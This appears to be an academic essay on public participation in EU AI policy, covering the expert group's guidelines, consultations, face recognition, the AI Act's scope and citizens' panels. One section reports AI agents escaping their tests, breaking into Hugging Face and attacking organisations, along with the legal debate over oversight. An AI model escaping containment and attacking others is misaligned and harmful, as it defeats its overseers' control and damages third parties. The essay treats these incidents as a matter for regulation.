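The group's draft included a short section on longer-term concerns, covering artificial consciousness, AI systems that make and act on their own moral judgements, and artificial general intelligence (AI able to do any intellectual task a human can) that improves itself without supervision. In a footnote, the group warned that such a system might depart from human values even if its designers had built them in carefully. The group wrote that these developments seemed improbable in 2018 but could be very harmful, and called for research to reduce the uncertainty.

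Members had not agreed on this section either, and they asked the public for input. The replies were divided in the same way as the group. Smuha writes that the experts argued about the subject until the last hour of their last meeting. According to Klöver and Fanta, Virginia Dignum, an ethicist, and Luciano Floridi, a philosopher, threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in. The final guidelines mention them only in a footnote, which says that some members thought such risks possible while "many others" considered them unrealistic.

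This episode supports Smuha's point about how members divided, because the reported leaders of the opposition were academics who worked on ethics. It also shows that seeking consensus is poorly suited to the anticipation that RRI called for, because people can consider where a technology might lead without agreeing on how likely each outcome is. The draft's proposal for more research would not have committed anyone to a prediction.

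### How open is "trustworthy AI"?

Stamboliev and Christiaens (2024), in *How empty is Trustworthy AI?*, offer a broader explanation for these compromises. They borrow the political theorist Ernesto Laclau's term "empty signifier" to describe "trustworthy AI". Novitzky and colleagues used the same phrase to criticise vague references to RRI, but for Stamboliev and Christiaens the vagueness has a purpose. Lawyers, ethicists and companies could all support trustworthy AI because each could read their own priorities into it. They argue that industry had the upper hand in this alliance, because it would develop the technology and ethics would be used to deal with the damage afterwards.

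Stamboliev and Christiaens's strongest evidence is that the group's section on tensions covers conflicts between ethical principles, such as preventing harm and respecting autonomy, but not conflicts between ethics and profit. They give the example of Amazon's recruitment software, which was biased against women. In that case, fairness conflicted with a cheaper way of sorting applications. They also point out that the assessment list is written for managers, who would be judging their own company's products.

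The history of the word "trustworthy" also fits their argument. Some commenters objected that people can trust only other people, not machines. The group kept the term and added a paragraph explaining that it also covered the people and organisations around a system.

The theory fits other parts of the text less well. Seven requirements and a long list of practical questions give "trustworthy AI" substantial content, and even Klöver and Fanta praised the guidelines for being concrete. Stamboliev and Christiaens also match the three components to three camps, with law for lawyers, ethics for ethicists and robustness for industry. But the draft had only two components, and the group separated law from ethics after commenters complained, so public criticism explains the division at least as much as the needs of an alliance do.

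Stamboliev and Christiaens go too far when they write that whether to pursue AI projects at all was "a priori off the table". The passage Smuha quotes allows for abandoning a particular system. Their claim is more convincing about AI in general. The group stated in the draft's opening summary that AI's benefits outweigh its risks "on the whole", and it wanted people to trust AI partly so that they would use it more. Respondents could dispute that judgement, but the Commission had already built its strategy on it. Stamboliev and Christiaens criticise the Commission for appointing experts instead of holding a public debate, and such a debate would have needed to start before April 2018.

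## Public input into the AI Act and what the Act covers

On 19 February 2020 the European Commission published a White Paper on AI, a document that sets out policy options before anyone drafts a law, along with an online survey. The survey covered support for the development and uptake of AI, options for regulating it, and safety and liability. Respondents could therefore influence a law earlier than those who had commented on the expert group's draft guidelines. But the Commission assumed in the survey that Europe should use more AI. The digital rights organisation Access Now disputed this. In a heading of its *Submission to the Consultation on the “White Paper on Artificial Intelligence”* (2020), it urged the Commission not to promote "indiscriminate uptake".

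### Who answered

The Commission received 1,215 contributions to the consultation, which closed on 14 June. According to the Commission's breakdown, which Rugani reproduces, individuals sent 406 (33 per cent), companies and business associations 352 (29 per cent), and civil society organisations 160 (13 per cent), including 22 trade unions and nine consumer groups. The rest came from academic institutions, public authorities and others.

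Individuals were the largest group, but only about 370 of them lived in or came from the EU, which is fewer than one in a million residents. A random sample of that size could still have given a rough idea of public opinion, but these respondents chose themselves. They had to hear about the consultation, care about the subject and find time for a technical questionnaire. Some also had help from EDRi's *Public consultation on the “White Paper on Artificial Intelligence”* (2020), a guide in which a network of digital rights groups proposed answers. Such coordination is legitimate, and companies do it through their associations too, but it means the totals partly measure how well each side organised. The replies are useful as arguments and as evidence of what organised groups wanted, but they cannot show what share of Europeans held a given view.

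*Artificial Intelligence across Europe* (Scantamburlo, Cortés and colleagues, 2023) analysed online interviews with 4,006 adults in eight EU countries, with quotas for age, gender and region. The interviews took place in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. Only 29.8 per cent of respondents had heard of the proposal and only 28.3 per cent had heard of the ethics guidelines, compared with 65.6 per cent for the EU's data protection law. These figures suggest that few people outside the field could have taken part in the consultations of 2019 and 2020.

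The survey also found that about two thirds of respondents approved of using AI in law enforcement, among the highest figures for any sector. In the consultation, by contrast, many respondents wanted tight limits on police technology. The two results are compatible, because people can approve of AI in policing generally and still object to face recognition in the street. Half of those interviewed rated their knowledge of AI as low, and the online sample had a higher share of graduates than the population.

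### Face recognition, from consultation to law

Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance, usually by comparing their faces with a database. It is the easiest issue to follow from the consultation into the law:

| Date | Stage | Treatment of remote biometric identification in public places |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | Early Commission plans | A five-year ban on face recognition, considered and soon dropped |
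| February 2020 | White Paper | A high-risk use with specific requirements |
| February to June 2020 | Consultation | 28 per cent want a general ban, 29 per cent want EU rules or guidelines before any use, and 20 per cent want more conditions |
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | A ban on real-time use for law enforcement, with exceptions |
| June 2023 | Parliament's position | A ban on real-time use by anyone, without exceptions |
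| June 2024 | Final Act | A ban on real-time use for law enforcement, with exceptions that normally require prior approval from a judge or independent authority |

Rugani connects the bans in the 2021 proposal with the criticism in the consultation. The sequence fits, since the Commission moved from treating the technology as high-risk to banning one use of it. However, the Commission had considered a ban before the consultation, so the replies did not introduce the idea. They probably helped to keep the option open, as the trade news site Biometric Update reported that the Commission had still not ruled out a ban that September.

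Supporters of a general ban also got much less than they wanted. Article 5 bans police from using real-time identification except to look for missing people and trafficking victims, to prevent an imminent attack, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes. The ban doesn't cover use by shops or stadiums, or police searches of recorded footage, although other rules apply to both. Parliament came closer to a general ban in 2023, but negotiations with governments brought the exceptions back. On this issue, elected politicians made larger changes to the text than any that can be traced to the consultation.

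The ban also applies only to use. A company can still develop a real-time face recognition system and sell it as a high-risk product.

### A law modelled on product safety

The AI Act follows the design of EU safety law for products such as toys and machinery. Most duties begin when a provider first makes a system available in the EU ("placing on the market"), or supplies it for first use or uses it itself ("putting into service"). EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace safety agency, describes four levels of risk. Article 5 prohibits the worst uses. High-risk systems under Article 6, such as software that ranks job applicants, must pass a conformity assessment, which checks them against the Act's requirements before sale. Under Article 50, providers must, for example, tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot. Most other systems face few new duties.

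The assessment covers data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy, and the provider carries it out for many high-risk systems. According to Rugani, the Commission derived these requirements from the expert group's guidelines, so the organisations that tested the group's checklist had some indirect influence on them.

But the whole assessment depends on the system's "intended purpose", which Article 3 leaves the provider to define. An assessor can find that recruitment software treats women unfairly or that managers cannot overrule it, but if the law allows software to rank people for jobs, the assessor has no remit to judge whether it should.

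The Act has separate exemptions for research, set out in *Article 2 Scope*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the 2024 text. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, such as a university's model for studying proteins. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, such as a company's work on its next chatbot. This second exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Under Recital 25, the law should respect freedom of science and not undermine research.

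There is a good case for these exemptions. Legislators cannot easily judge which lines of research will prove valuable, and requiring a licence to investigate a question would seriously restrict academic freedom. Public funding is a gentler way to steer research, but the EU's research programmes gave citizens little influence over digital research, and they do not control what companies do with their own money. Neither policy therefore covers a company's early decisions about which AI to develop.

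### Is it only a product law?

Some of the Act's most important rules ban particular uses of AI, which critics overlook when they say that it only regulates products. Article 5 prohibits social scoring and, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, emotion recognition at work and in schools. These bans apply however accurate a system is, because legislators rejected the purpose itself. In effect, the EU adopted some of the red lines that its expert group had failed to agree on.

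Even so, the bans mostly apply when a system is sold or used. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added a ban on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It applies both to people who use a system for this purpose and to companies that supply one without adequate safeguards. But under recital 12, the ban should not stop providers from "developing the technical capabilities" to generate images.

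The rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, apply earlier in development. Under Article 55, providers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic risks". Fortune (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of control among them. The Commission told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that these duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. In pre-training, a model learns from vast amounts of data, long before customers see it.

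This takes the Act beyond a product law in when it applies. It does not give the public a say in what the models are for, because a provider can meet these duties by showing that a model is safe enough. The rules therefore require some of what RRI calls anticipation, but they do not require inclusion.

### The agents that escaped their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, which act on their own over many steps, had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies volunteered documents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Office found the documents insufficient and demanded more information.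 By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

Both incidents happened during testing, which raises the legal question of whether the Act covers them. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report, quotes an unnamed Commission official who partly agreed. The official said "We won't enforce in the testing phase," but added that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

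Scannell's reading of Article 2(8) is the more natural one if the provision is read on its own. The exception for real-world testing helps the Commission less than it seems to, because the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended these agents to attack other organisations. The Commission's better argument is that duties that last a model's whole life would mean little if they stopped applying whenever the provider ran a test.

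That argument is easier to make about a model already on sale. But according to OpenAI's technical report, the model with the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face attack was a research model that OpenAI used only internally. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that even unreleased models may fall under the Act. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that experts have not agreed on how far the AI Office can use its powers on a model still being tested, and described the Act as "product legislation". Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the AI Office has the legal powers and mainly needs political backing and staff.

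If the Commission's interpretation prevails, companies will have to contain experimental models more carefully, which would extend the Act considerably into the laboratory. But the official's version would apply only after a model has escaped. It also concerns how safely companies conduct their research, so a company could comply fully and still decide by itself which abilities to give its next model.

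### Citizens' panels

A citizens' panel can avoid the main weakness of an open consultation, which is that participants select themselves. Organisers recruit people at random, usually balancing them by age, gender and education, and give them time to hear evidence and change their minds. Belgium held a panel on AI during its presidency of the Council in the first half of 2024. Sixty randomly selected residents met over three weekends between February and April and drew up recommendations for EU policy makers.

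The panel came too late to influence the text of the AI Act. Parliament and the national governments had reached a political agreement in December 2023, and Parliament approved the text on 13 March 2024, while the panel was still at work. The participants could offer ideas for carrying out the law or for later policy, but not for the bans or the research exemptions. They also all came from one country, so they could not represent the EU's population.

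The Commission had shown in 2023 that it could consult the public earlier and more broadly. It brought together around 150 randomly selected people from across the EU and asked what should guide the development of "desirable and fair" virtual worlds. They made 23 recommendations before the Commission published its strategy on virtual worlds that July. Asking people what is desirable is much closer to upstream engagement than surveying them on regulatory options. None of the Commission's later panels, up to the end of 2025, was devoted to AI. They dealt with energy efficiency, hatred in society, the EU budget and fairness between generations.

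*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-round survey of European AI experts conducted in 2024. In the first round, respondents chose the three most important gaps in the EU's approach from a list of ten. Forty-five per cent chose the lack of tools for participation by citizens and civil society, which came joint second behind the concentration of power in large American companies, chosen by 55 per cent.

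The 45 per cent amounts to ten people. Only 22 experts answered the first round and 29 took part overall, out of 203 invited, and very few worked in industry. When the same experts ranked five aspects of AI governance by importance, citizen participation came last. Their ratings of new mechanisms such as citizens' panels are more useful. On average, they gave these 4.1 out of 5 for desirability but only 2.8 for likelihood. Several warned against token participation, and one thought it even more important to create procedures that citizens' views could feed into. The Belgian panel's recommendations, for example, had no assured place in the legislative process.

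### Consultation after the law

Once the Act was in place, the Commission consulted mostly people with a professional interest in it. This is sensible for technical rules, which need input from people who know how the systems work. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025. More than 1,000 participants contributed, including AI companies, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups. In June and July 2025, the Commission also collected practical examples for its guidelines on high-risk systems.

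The Digital Omnibus shows that such input can change binding law. The 2024 Act required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. The amendment replaced this with a duty to support staff in learning about AI, and recital 8 cites stakeholders' experience and data on the burden for smaller companies as reasons. The amendment also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Recital 2 refers to consultations in which stakeholders had shown a need for additional measures, although late technical standards were another reason for changing the law. Companies that must comply with a rule have the motive and knowledge to document its costs, while the people it protects may not know it exists.

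### Who should decide?

Rugani wants consultation to continue throughout the life of the Act, with the European AI Alliance as a permanent forum. Its members could help decide which systems to prohibit and which to regulate strictly as the technology changes. This would improve on occasional surveys, but it is less democratic than it sounds. Rugani thinks consultation in this field is probably most useful for gathering expertise, because most citizens find AI hard to understand. The forum would also discuss risk categories, so it would still be downstream consultation.

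Troels Krarup and Maja Horst are more critical in *European artificial intelligence policy as digital single market making* (2023). They interpret EU AI policy chiefly as an effort to build a single digital market, in which ethical rules help the technology to spread. The law offers some support for this. The EU based the Digital Omnibus on Article 114 of its treaty, which allows it to harmonise national rules for the internal market, and the first recital lists the working of that market and the uptake of AI among the Act's aims, alongside protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. But Article 114 is weak evidence of motive, because the EU has no general power to legislate on technology and often relies on this article for laws with other goals. The bans on social scoring and emotion recognition are also hard to explain as attempts to promote AI.

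Defenders of the Act can reply that its mandate came from elections. Voters choose the European Parliament directly, and the governments in the Council answer to national parliaments. Unlike 406 self-selected individuals, these politicians can be removed from office and have to weigh the interests of people who never answer surveys. This is a strong defence of the Act as a law, supported by Parliament's push for a wider ban on face recognition than the Commission had proposed. But it is weaker as a defence of how Europe chose what AI to develop, because legislators exempted most of the development stage from the Act and left that choice to companies, researchers and the officials who fund them.
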